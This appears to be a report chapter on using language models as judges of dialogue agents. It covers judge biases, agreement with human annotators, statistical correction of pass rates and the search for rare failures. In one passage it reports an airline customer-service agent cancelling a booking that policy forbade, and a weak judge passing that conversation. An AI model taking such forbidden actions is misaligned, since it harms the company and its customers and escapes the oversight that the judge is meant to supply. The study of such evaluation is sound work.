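A panel of different models can also offset any one model's peculiarities. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 454 HealthBench criteria. Pairs of models agreed on 84% to 91% of the criteria, and all three agreed on 81.5%. If three judges were each right 85% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right 94% of the time. Real models probably share some errors, which would make the gain smaller.

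### MT-Bench

LLM judges became common after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, on subjects from creative writing to mathematics. The researchers had GPT-4 choose between two models' answers and compared its choices with people's. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

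These results come from GPT-4, which is long out of date, and from short exchanges. Deng, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) that such evaluations usually cover single turns or short segments, so they reveal little about how quality changes during a long conversation.

### Matching people better than they match each other

Shoaeinaeini and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer judges. They generated 9,000 conversations in which a simulated user with a set personality booked a hotel or restaurant. For 175 pairs of conversations, two workers from Prolific each chose which agent the user would find more satisfying or answered "about the same". The two workers agreed on 47.4% of the pairs. Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini agreed with individual workers 59.0% of the time on average.

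This sounds as if the judges were better than people, but noise in the human ratings can produce the same pattern. Suppose two annotators' scores combine a shared view of each reply, with a variance of 0.25, and unrelated personal errors, each with a variance of 0.75. Their scores then correlate at 0.25. A judge without any error would report the shared view exactly, and its correlation with each annotator would be

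0.25 / (√1 × √0.25) = 0.5

So even a perfect judge would reach only 0.5, which is still twice the annotators' correlation with each other.

A mediocre judge can also agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. For example, a judge might only count expressions of sympathy, and this count might correlate at 0.6 with the annotators' shared view. If each annotator correlates at 0.5 with that view, the judge's correlation with each annotator would be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, higher than the 0.25 between annotators. But the average of two annotators would correlate at 0.63 with the shared view, slightly higher than the judge. Exceeding human agreement therefore shows at most that a judge is closer to the shared view than a single noisy annotator is. The judge may still be worse than a panel, and the shared view may be wrong.

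The same reasoning puts the booking study's judges in a fairly good light. When neither side called a tie, two workers agreed 65.1% of the time. If each worker independently picks the more popular agent with probability a, then

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.651

which gives a = 0.775. A perfect judge would therefore agree with a worker about 77.5% of the time, and the actual judges managed 76.3%. They were close to the most that the workers' noise allows.

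The judges' weakness was that they called too few ties. Workers answered "about the same" in 22% of their ratings, while Gemma 4 did so for 0.6% of pairs and GPT-5-mini for 7.4%. An evaluator who relied on these judges would see winners where people often saw no difference. The workers were guessing what a simulated user would like, so the study can't show whether they or the judges could predict a real user's satisfaction.

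### Known biases

Evaluators have named several biases in LLM judges, and each has a fairly simple test.

| Bias | What the judge favours | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The reply in a particular place, often the first | Judge each pair in both orders and count how often the winner changes |
| Length | The longer reply | Pad a reply without adding information and see whether it wins |
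| Style | A certain tone or format | Rewrite a reply in another style with the same content and compare the scores |
| Self-preference | Text from the same model or a related one | Compare the judge's scores for its own and other models' replies with people's scores for both |
| Leniency | High scores or passes in general | Subtract people's average score from the judge's, or count wrong passes and wrong failures separately |

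#### Position and length

In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 picked the same winner only 65% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. To test for length bias, they took answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of it. GPT-3.5 and the first version of Claude preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

Such results don't establish how current models behave. In November 2026, Im listed position, length and self-preference as documented biases, citing evidence from 2023 and 2024. The wide gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggests that crude padding has less effect on stronger models, but evaluators should run both tests on the judge they plan to use.

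Shoaeinaeini and colleagues showed each pair in a random order, which stops position from favouring one system. Position bias can still make the difference between systems look smaller than it is. If the judge chooses by position alone in 30% of pairs, and the better system wins 80% of the others, that system wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 71% of all pairs. Judging every pair in both orders, and counting a changed verdict as a tie, would show how many pairs the judge had decided by position.

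#### Style

Models from 2026 still seem to give higher scores for a certain style. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) compared experts' comments on counselling sessions with the reasons four recent models gave for their scores. The models' reasons often included praise for a respectful tone, clear structure and quick progress towards a plan. The experts more often objected that the counsellor was directive and reflected the client's emotions only superficially.

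A judge may also score the tidy prose of language models higher than real speech. Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues (2026), in *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System*, had GPT-4o-mini score recorded practice consultations between medical students, along with imitations by four language models. For naturalness, the imitations by three of the models scored 3.40 to 3.60 out of 5, while the recordings scored 3.21. The researchers suspect that hesitations and other features of speech lowered the recordings' scores. Scoring the same recordings with the hesitations removed would test this.

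#### Self-preference

The evidence on self-preference is mixed. In the French study, GPT-4o-mini wrote one of the four sets of imitations that it judged. It gave its own set the highest mark on four of the five qualities scored from 1 to 5, though by small margins. On the checklist of what the doctor should do, it ranked its own set last. Its dialogues might have been more natural and coherent than the others, so detecting favouritism would require human scores for all four sets.

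*StoryMI* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-Nano's scores for its own counselling dialogues with those from an unrelated model, GLM-5. GPT-5-Nano gave them an average of 4.45 out of 5, and GLM-5 gave them 4.69. The paper concludes that GPT-5-Nano didn't inflate its own scores, but a judge that is strict with every model can still favour itself. GPT-5-Nano scored its own dialogues 0.24 points below GLM-5 and the other five models' dialogues 0.13 points below on average, so it was slightly harder on its own. However, when the comparison includes only the three other models that both judges ranked in the top four, GPT-5-Nano was 0.18 points easier on its own. Neither difference is large enough to show whether it favours itself.

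#### Leniency

Language models are still lenient judges, at least for broad judgments of quality. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compares scores from four models and three experts with psychiatric training on replies to 1,000 messages about mental health. Each message had nine replies by language models and one by a person. For empathy in the language models' replies, the judges' scores were 0.58 to 0.82 points higher than the experts' on a five-point scale, even though the researchers left out each judge's scores for its own replies.

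The judges in that study ranked the nine models' empathy much as the experts did, with coefficients of 0.84 to 0.91. These figures are based on each model's average over 1,000 replies, so they don't show that a judge can tell which of two replies is less empathetic. Agreement on safety was lower, at 0.26 to 0.69, perhaps partly because the experts' averages for the nine models differed by only half a point.

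Model judges can be less lenient when each question is narrow. In *ShellBench* (2026), a test of agents on everyday computer tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol judged the agents' work against specific criteria. It passed 12 of the 76 criteria that people marked as failed, and failed 16 of the 202 that people marked as passed. It matched the human consensus on 89.9% of the sampled decisions (κ = 0.75).

### When leniency changes the winner

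The counselling study by Kiuchi and colleagues shows why evaluators can't assume that a judge shifts every score by the same amount. If a judge added 1.5 points to every score, it would still rank agents correctly, and evaluators could correct the shift with a sample of human scores.

The researchers used 18 Japanese counselling sessions in which language models played both counsellor and client. Fifteen experts scored the sessions from 1 to 5, with eight to ten scoring each one. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 each scored every session three times at their highest reasoning settings. All four rated overall quality higher than the experts did, by 1.17 to 1.93 points.

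GPT-4 Turbo was the counsellor in twelve sessions, six with a minimal prompt and six with a structured prompt that made it reflect the client's words back twice before each question. The table compares the average scores for overall quality and for partnership (working with the client as an equal).

| | Experts | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
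| Overall, minimal prompt | 2.39 | 4.61 | 4.72 | 4.03 | 4.44 |
| Overall, structured prompt | 3.22 | 4.14 | 4.92 | 3.97 | 3.97 |
| Partnership, minimal prompt | 2.09 | 2.61 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.94 |
| Partnership, structured prompt | 3.20 | 4.00 | 4.42 | 3.19 | 3.83 |

The experts clearly preferred the structured prompt. On overall quality, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 scored the minimal one about half a point higher, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the two almost equally. A developer who relied on any of these three scores would have had no reason to adopt the structured prompt. On partnership, all four judges gave the higher score to the same prompt as the experts. Asking about a specific quality therefore improved agreement with the experts more than choosing a particular judge did.

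The experts are also an imperfect standard. A single expert's scores had a reliability of only 0.20 to 0.26 on four of the five qualities, and the researchers held no calibration session. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of nine experts has a reliability of about 0.69 to 0.76, which is high enough to take a 0.83-point gap between the two prompts seriously.

A single expert's reliability was 0.03 on the fifth quality, how the counsellor responded to the client's arguments against changing. The simulated clients rarely resisted, so there was little to score. All four judges still gave this quality high marks, with averages above 4. The rubric should have offered "not applicable" for sessions in which the client didn't resist.

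### Checklists and general impressions

The French study suggests that judges are more reliable on checklists. In the practice consultations, one student played the doctor, another played the patient, and a third played the examiner, who marked whether the doctor had completed steps such as asking about allergies. On 67 recordings, GPT-4o-mini's checklist scores agreed moderately with human evaluators' scores (an intraclass correlation of 0.41). Agreement rose to 0.85 for consultations that involved only a patient and no documents. Part of the difference may arise because a judge that is given only a transcript can't see the documents the speakers are discussing, such as an X-ray.

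The judge's naturalness scores correlated only weakly with the human average (0.08). However, this figure comes from just 12 dialogues, each rated by two people without medical training, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.6. The raters also barely agreed with each other (0.13), so even a perfect judge would have reached a correlation of only about 0.5 with their average.

StoryMI offers a better test because its human scores were more reliable on one quality. Two experts scored 120 simulated sessions of motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out the client's own reasons for change. They agreed well on how closely the counsellor followed the method (weighted κ = 0.79). On this quality, the experts' scores had a correlation of only 0.11 with GPT-5-Nano's and 0.17 with GLM-5's, which is too low to be explained by noise in the experts' scores.

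The same judges did better on whether the session made progress, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.54, but their correlations on empathy were close to zero. Empathy scores were near the top of the scale and varied too little to correlate strongly. GLM-5 gave GPT-5-Nano's dialogues an average of 4.98 out of 5, and the experts' averages for two of the six models were also above 4.9.

The rubric asked for one score from 1 to 5 for following a counselling method over the whole session. This seems observable, but finding one act in one message is an easier task for a judge. In *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026), GPT-5-mini labelled whether each message from a coding agent asked the user for information, and its labels closely matched people's (κ = 0.87). An evaluator could divide the method score similarly by having the judge label each question and reflection, then counting them.

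### A consistent judge can be consistently wrong

Im compared a judge's consistency with its accuracy on tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent talks with a simulated customer and can change airline bookings or shop orders. Unlike most open-ended conversations, these tasks have a correct outcome, so the benchmark can check the final database against the one the agent should have produced.

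GPT-4.1-mini judged 2,160 conversations twice each. It gave the same verdict both times 98.2% of the time, but agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of the conversations. It passed about 96% of them, including 929 of the 1,007 that the benchmark failed. A judge that passed every conversation without reading it would have repeated its verdict 100% of the time and agreed with the benchmark on 53.4% of the conversations. After correcting for chance, GPT-4.1-mini's agreement with the benchmark was about 0.07.

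The benchmark's scoring could have been wrong, so Im and a colleague independently labelled whether the agent had handled the task correctly in 120 conversations, then resolved their disagreements. The benchmark's scoring matched the agreed labels 81.8% of the time and the judge's verdicts matched them 58.4% of the time, with the sample weighted to represent all the conversations.

In one conversation, a customer asked the agent to cancel a booking, which the airline's policy didn't allow. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed it. The human labels included 11 such forbidden changes. Im then tried a stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, and gave both judges the full transcripts, with and without the company's policy. Im compared them with a simple rule that checked only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent had made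 one.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Correct conversations failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |

The stronger judge was better without the policy, though it still missed more than half of the forbidden changes. Adding the policy made it stricter but not more accurate, since it caught every forbidden change but also failed most of the good conversations. The simple rule did well because someone had already worked out which tasks called for a change, much as whoever writes a MultiChallenge question works out which detail matters. The rule can't check whether the agent made the right change.

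Repeatability is a poor basis even for choosing between two judges. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two small, older models. LLaMA-3-8B gave identical scores in repeated runs more often than Qwen2.5-7B (97.3% against 92.3%), but its scores correlated less well with human scores.

A low reliability coefficient can also be misleading. In the counselling study, the reliability of a single run ranged from 0.33 to 0.96, with the lowest values for responses to the client's arguments against change. Claude Opus 4.8 gave these responses a 4 in every run for all six sessions with the minimal prompt. Those scores were perfectly repeatable, but identical scores don't add to the differences between sessions that the coefficient depends on.

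### Crowdworkers, experts and LLM judges

The figures below come from different tasks, so they give only a rough idea of the trade-offs. The LLM judge's cost is for a small model, and a strong model that reasons at length costs more.

| | Crowdworkers | Experts | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Shoaeinaeini and colleagues paid $12 an hour. Ji and colleagues paid about 17 cents per conversation, including the chat itself. | Kiuchi and colleagues paid outside experts 500 yen for scoring three sessions, a token sum. | Im spent $5.10 on judging 2,160 conversations twice, about a quarter of a cent per conversation. |
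| Speed | Finch and colleagues' selected annotators took about 3 minutes to rate a conversation and 26 minutes to label every behaviour in it. | Badawi and colleagues' experts took 5 to 10 minutes per message with its ten replies, or 80 to 170 hours in all. | Three of Kiuchi and colleagues' judges produced 810 scores within two days. |
| Repeatability | Two workers agreed on 47.4% of pairs in the booking study. Average scores for whole systems correlated at 0.97 between Ji and colleagues' first two runs. | A single expert's reliability was 0.03 to 0.26 in the counselling study. | Im's judge repeated 98.2% of its verdicts. Reliability between runs was 0.33 to 0.96 in the counselling study. |
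| Known bias | Kumar and colleagues' crowdworkers scored empathy higher than experts on 18 of 21 questions. | Professional outlook matters: one of Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists gave 92% of replies the same low score for boundaries. | Overall quality scores were 1.17 to 1.93 points above the experts' in the counselling study. |
| What they can perceive | How a reply strikes an ordinary reader, and how a conversation felt if they took part in it. They may miss professional errors. | Errors of fact and technique in their field. Kumar and colleagues' experts predicted poorly how understood the recipients felt (0.11). | Specific acts in the text they receive. They can't see missing documents or hear tone of voice, and StoryMI's judges barely tracked experts' scores for empathy. |

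## Checking an automatic judge and correcting its scores

Evaluators can use a few hundred human labels to check whether an LLM judge is good enough to use. The same labels can correct the judge's average score over thousands of conversations.

### Why one agreement figure is a weak check

The usual check is to report how often the judge's answers match the majority answer of several annotators. That figure is hard to interpret because individual annotators don't always match the majority either.

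Suppose annotators independently give the right answer to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time. A fourth annotator would match the majority of the other three 74% of the time, so a judge that also matches it 74% of the time is as good as a person. If the annotators were right 95% of the time, a fourth would match the majority 94% of the time, and that judge would be poor.

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports, from Google's guidance on auditing judges, that a lenient judge can also get a high figure when most replies are acceptable.

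### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the judge with individual annotators instead. Their test checks whether the judge represents a group of annotators about as well as one of its own members does:

1. At least three annotators and the judge independently score the same random sample of items.
2. The evaluator leaves out one annotator and measures how closely that person matches the others on each item. With categories, this is the share of the others who gave the same answer. With numerical scores, it is the typical gap between the scores.
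3. The evaluator measures how closely the judge matches the same remaining annotators.
4. The judge gets a point for every item on which it does at least as well as the person left out, and the person gets a point for every item on which they do at least as well as the judge. Both get a point for a tie. Dividing by the number of items gives two proportions, ρ(judge) and ρ(person).
5. Because the judge is cheaper, the evaluator subtracts an allowance, ε, from the person's proportion. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
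6. The judge wins against this person if a paired t-test shows that ρ(judge) is significantly higher than ρ(person) − ε.
7. The evaluator repeats the comparison for every annotator and corrects for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the judge does better than an expert on 10 of 100 replies, worse on 15 and equally well on 75. The judge's proportion is 0.85 and the expert's is 0.90. The difference of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.05, so with ε = 0.2,

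t = (0.05 − 0.20) / 0.05 = −3

The judge wins (p ≈ 0.002), although the expert did slightly better. With ε = 0.1, t is −1 and the judge doesn't win. Passing therefore means only that the judge isn't much worse than a person. In the experiments, nearly every judge passed with ε above 0.3 and nearly every judge failed with ε below 0.05. Evaluators should therefore choose ε before they see the results.

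The test needs at least 30 items. In most of the experiments, 50 to 100 items were enough for a good judge to pass with ε = 0.2, and 100 to 150 with ε = 0.1.

#### Which judges passed

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. Adding four scored examples to the prompt helped nearly every judge, while asking for reasoning before the score often made results worse.

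In one of the two datasets about conversation, four experts assessed the emotional support that chatbots had offered to queer young people. GPT-4o won against three of the four experts overall. Of the ten qualities scored, all the judge models passed on sensitivity but failed on four others, which often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. Evaluators should therefore test a judge on each quality separately.

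The other was MT-Bench, the only dataset on which no judge passed. GPT-4o matched the majority of three experts 68% of the time, slightly more often than two experts matched each other (66%), yet it won against none of them. This may be partly because each item had only about two annotators on average, so leaving one out usually left only one person to compare against.

#### A version for crowdworkers

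The original test requires all annotators to score the same items, which crowdworkers rarely do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with several human scores each and computes Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one human score per item with the judge's and computes alpha again.

By default, the judge passes if the data show that it raises disagreement (1 − α) by less than 10%. If people's α is 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60, so α with the judge included must stay above 0.34.

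Across 20 datasets and 18 models, judges passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations (35%). The figure rose to 47% when Omar and colleagues counted each judge's best result from five prompting techniques, though picking the best result afterwards probably overstates how well the judges perform. About 100 items were often enough for the test. Omar and colleagues recommend it only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that annotators agree too little for a judge to reproduce their judgments.

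#### What a pass can't show

Neither test can detect an error that all the annotators share. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the labels are categories, the judge that does best on their test always gives the majority's answer, even if the majority has misread the rubric.

A judge can also pass the test without matching the views of a smaller group of annotators. When those views matter, Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group.

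A judge can look better than it is when people give nearly every item the same score. In one dataset of summaries, people gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. A small Mistral model that also gave mostly top scores did at least as well as a person on 87% of items, compared with about 45% for the other models. But across all the qualities in that dataset, the correlation between its scores and people's was only 0.12. Giving more weight to items with rare scores reduces this problem.

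Weak annotators make the test easier to pass as well, so evaluators should report how well the annotators agreed with each other.

### When more than one rating is reasonable

Both tests treat each person's single answer as that person's whole opinion. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study items for which a careful rater may find several answers reasonable. If the form allows only one answer, a person and a model that find the same answers reasonable may still pick different ones.

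Suppose annotators answer "Could this reply hurt a distressed user?" for 100 replies. For 60 replies, they find only "no" reasonable. For the other 40, they find both answers reasonable, but choose "no" when they have to pick one. Judge A marks the same answers as reasonable for every reply, but picks "yes" when both are reasonable. Judge B marks only "no" as reasonable for all 100 replies.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
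|---|---|---|
| Matches people's single choices | 60% | 100% |
| Matches the answers people find reasonable | 100% | 60% |

A developer who compares single choices would select judge B. But if the developer wants a human to review every reply that someone could reasonably find hurtful, judge B would miss all 40 of them.

Guerdan and colleagues collect response sets, in which people and judges mark every answer they consider reasonable rather than choose only one. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected using single choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

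Response sets are simple to collect for yes-or-no questions, because an evaluator can add a "maybe" option and tell annotators to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. A scale from 1 to 5 has 31 possible response sets, so it needs more data. The evaluator must also decide how many people have to find an answer reasonable before it counts, a cutoff that Guerdan and colleagues regard as a matter of policy.

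### Correcting 10,000 scores with 300 human labels

An automatic judge whose scores differ somewhat from people's can still be useful if evaluators measure the difference. Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 conversations. People label 300 other conversations from the same system, chosen at random. The judge passes 81% of these, and people pass 76%. The judge's pass rate is 5 percentage points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 80 − 5 = 75%.

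This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimator as

corrected rate = p̂ − (1/m) Σ(Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ)

Here p̂ is the judge's pass rate on the large set, m is the number of conversations with human labels, and Ŷⱼ and Yⱼ are the judge's verdict and the human verdict on conversation j (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure). The estimator is unbiased even if the judge is biased. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents this approach as an alternative to building a better judge.

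The conversations that people label must be a random sample. If people label only conversations that users complained about, the sample won't show the judge's average error on ordinary ones.

#### How precise the correction is

The variance of the estimate has two parts:

variance = p(1 − p)/n + [D − (p − θ)²]/m

n is the number of conversations that only the judge scores, p is its pass rate, θ is people's pass rate, and D is the share of conversations on which the two disagree. More judged conversations reduce only the first part.

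Suppose the 300 labelled conversations break down like this:

| | People pass | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 216 | 27 |
| Judge fails | 12 | 45 |

The judge and people disagree on 39 conversations, so D = 0.13. The first and second parts of the variance are 0.000016 and 0.000425. The square root of their sum is the standard error, 2.1 points.

| Estimate | Pass rate | 95% confidence interval |
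|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 conversations | 80% | 79.2% to 80.8% |
| People alone, 300 conversations | 76% | 71.2% to 80.8% |
| Judge corrected with the human labels | 75% | 70.9% to 79.1% |

The judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't account for the judge's bias. The correction makes the 300 human labels as informative as about 410 labels without a judge. Judging a million conversations instead of 10,000 would barely narrow the corrected interval, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample.

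Comparing two systems takes more labels, since the judge's scores may be biased toward one of them. With 300 labels for each, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so only a gap of roughly 6 points or more would be statistically significant.

#### When it saves labels

The correction can make the estimate less precise if the judge is poor. If this judge disagreed with people on 30% of conversations, the standard error would be 3.2 points, compared with 2.5 using the human labels alone.

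A weighted version avoids this:

corrected rate = people's rate on the sample + w × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the sample)

Setting w = 1 gives the estimator above, and setting w = 0 ignores the judge. The best weight depends on how strongly the judge's verdicts correlate with people's. In the example it is about 0.66, which gives an estimate of 75.3%. With this weight, the 300 human labels give about the same precision as 480 would without the judge.

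With this method, m human labels are worth at most m/(1 − r²) labels, where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends an r² of at least 0.4, which makes each human label worth about 1.5 labels.

Some recent judges fall far short of that. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched people's preferences between chatbots' answers 68% of the time, but the correlation was only 0.18. By this formula, 300 labels would be worth at most 310.

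### Correcting with sensitivity and specificity

Another correction uses the judge's sensitivity (q₁), the share of good conversations it passes, and its specificity (q₀), the share of bad ones it fails. In the table above, q₁ = 216/228 = 0.947 and q₀ = 45/72 = 0.625.

The judge's pass rate combines correct passes and wrong ones:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for the true pass rate gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

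With p = 0.80, the result is 0.425/0.572, or 74.3%, close to the 75% from the other method.

With this correction, the labelled sample can contain a different share of failures from the large set. A team could make half the sample failures to measure specificity more precisely. Subtracting the average difference would then overcorrect, because with these error rates the judge's scores would be 16 points too high on the sample but only about 5 points too high on ordinary conversations.

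The formula assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the new conversations, which may not be true for a new system. If the judge passes 90% of an updated agent's conversations, the formula gives a true pass rate of 92%. But if the new agent's failures are more polished and the judge now catches only 40% of them, the true rate is 86%. The team would need labels for the new agent's conversations to find out.

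The formula also fails for a judge that hardly distinguishes good from bad, because the denominator is then close to zero. In Im's customer-service study, the figures for GPT-4.1-mini imply a denominator of about 0.06, which would magnify any error in the judge's pass rate about 16 times.

Neither correction resolves disagreement among annotators about the correct answer. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) assumes that annotators agree or settle their differences by a rule fixed in advance. Guerdan and colleagues point out that prediction-powered methods usually treat one forced choice per item as the gold label. The corrected score therefore estimates how people would answer when forced to choose, including any bias this introduces.

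### Finding rare failures

An accurate pass rate doesn't help a developer find the few conversations that went badly wrong. Suppose 10 of 10,000 replies contain a serious failure. A judge catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the good replies, which is another 100. Only 9 of its 109 flags, or 8%, are real. In general,

precision = πs / [πs + (1 − π)f]

where π is the share of replies that are failures, s is the share of failures the judge catches and f is the share of good replies it wrongly flags. Reducing f to 0.1% would raise precision to 47%.

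*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that automatic judges at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months. A second model confirmed only 6% of them. The second model may have missed some real failures, but analysts were clearly spending much of their time on false alarms.

The company used 21 judges, each looking for one kind of failure, such as excessive praise or mishandling a student in crisis. The team made three changes:

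- Many judges now score a reply up to five times, and the reply gets a flag only if it fails every time.
- The team chose the model for each judge separately.
- Most rubrics now reserve a failure for clear cases. The old rubric on praise could fail a reply for three praising phrases, even if the reply also gave useful corrections.

They measured the effect on 2,482 invented test cases:

| | Before | After |
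|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real failures among them | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

The two columns aren't fully comparable. People checked all 88 later flags by hand, but the team used fixed rules to dismiss many of the earlier ones and may have dismissed some real failures. The team also tuned the judges on these cases, so precision may be lower on new cases.

Repeated scoring works best against random errors. If runs were independent, a judge with a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a reply would do so five times in a row only 0.001% of the time. But for three of the judges, going from one run to three with the same rubric cut flags by only about 40%, so most of their false alarms were probably mistakes they repeated from run to run. Rohlfs and colleagues think the rubric changes helped most.

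Counting a failure only when every run of the judge flags it also excludes real failures that the judge flags only sometimes. If the judge has a 60% chance of flagging a borderline failure, five independent runs would all flag it about 8% of the time.

#### The limits of an invented test set

To check that the judges still caught serious failures, the team built a second set of 570 invented cases, each with an obvious failure. The judges caught all of them after the changes, whereas individual judges had caught between 73% and 100% before. Using this set, the team also rejected a student-safety rubric that passed a reply ignoring a student's distress.

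The judges caught every case, but they may still miss some serious failures. Some judges had only 12 cases, and a perfect score on 12 is statistically compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. For the largest group, 79 cases, the lower limit is 95.4%.

The selection of cases matters more, since the team dropped borderline cases and kept only those on which people and several LLM judges agreed. A set chosen partly because LLM judges recognise its failures can't show how often they miss less obvious ones. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and describe the result as a check on obvious failures.

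Many of MagicSchool's judges also read only a single reply, which reduces cost but hides any failure that depends on an earlier message.

People can look for missed failures by reading conversations that the judge passed, but a small random sample reveals little about rare failures. If they read 300 conversations and find no serious failure, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 100 in 10,000. They will find more failures by also reading conversations on which repeated runs of the judge disagreed. When estimating the overall failure rate, they have to give these conversations less weight because they read a larger share of them.

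### Dividing the work between people and the judge

A team that evaluates a dialogue agent regularly could divide the work like this:

1. **Assign each question.** The judge marks specific acts in the text, such as whether a reply suggests a next step. Users report whether they felt understood. Experts set the standard for safety and mental health, where *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) sees the greatest need for human oversight.
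2. **Test people first.** Three or more annotators independently score about 100 random items. If their agreement is below 0.2, the team improves the rubric or keeps the question with people. If several answers are often reasonable, the team collects response sets.
3. **Test the judge on each question.** The team runs the alternative annotator test with an allowance chosen in advance, and counts wrong passes and wrong failures separately. A judge that fails the test may still help with a corrected average, but shouldn't decide individual cases.
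4. **Score and correct.** The judge scores every conversation, and people label a random sample from each system without seeing the judge's verdicts. The team reports the corrected rate with its confidence interval. At the pace of ABC-Eval's annotators, rating 300 whole conversations takes about 14 hours.
5. **Look for serious failures separately.** People read every serious flag, conversations on which the judge's runs disagree, and a random sample of those it passes.
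6. **Keep collecting human labels.** Even an accurate judge can't perfectly reproduce people's preferences, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that reliable rankings require continued human sampling. A better judge can make the sample smaller.

The team should recheck the judge whenever its model, prompt or rubric changes. At MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade to one judge's model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in one day, and the staff had to investigate before they could rule out a real decline.

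A fixed set of old conversations with human labels makes it faster to check whether a new version of the judge has contributed to a change in scores. If the new version scores these conversations very differently from the old one, the measurement has changed, whether or not the agent has too. The human labels then show which version is closer to people's judgment.

A fixed set of old conversations can't show how well the judge scores a new agent or conversations with new kinds of users. Fresh human labels are needed after either change, and also when the pass rate shifts suddenly and the judge's results on the fixed set don't explain why.
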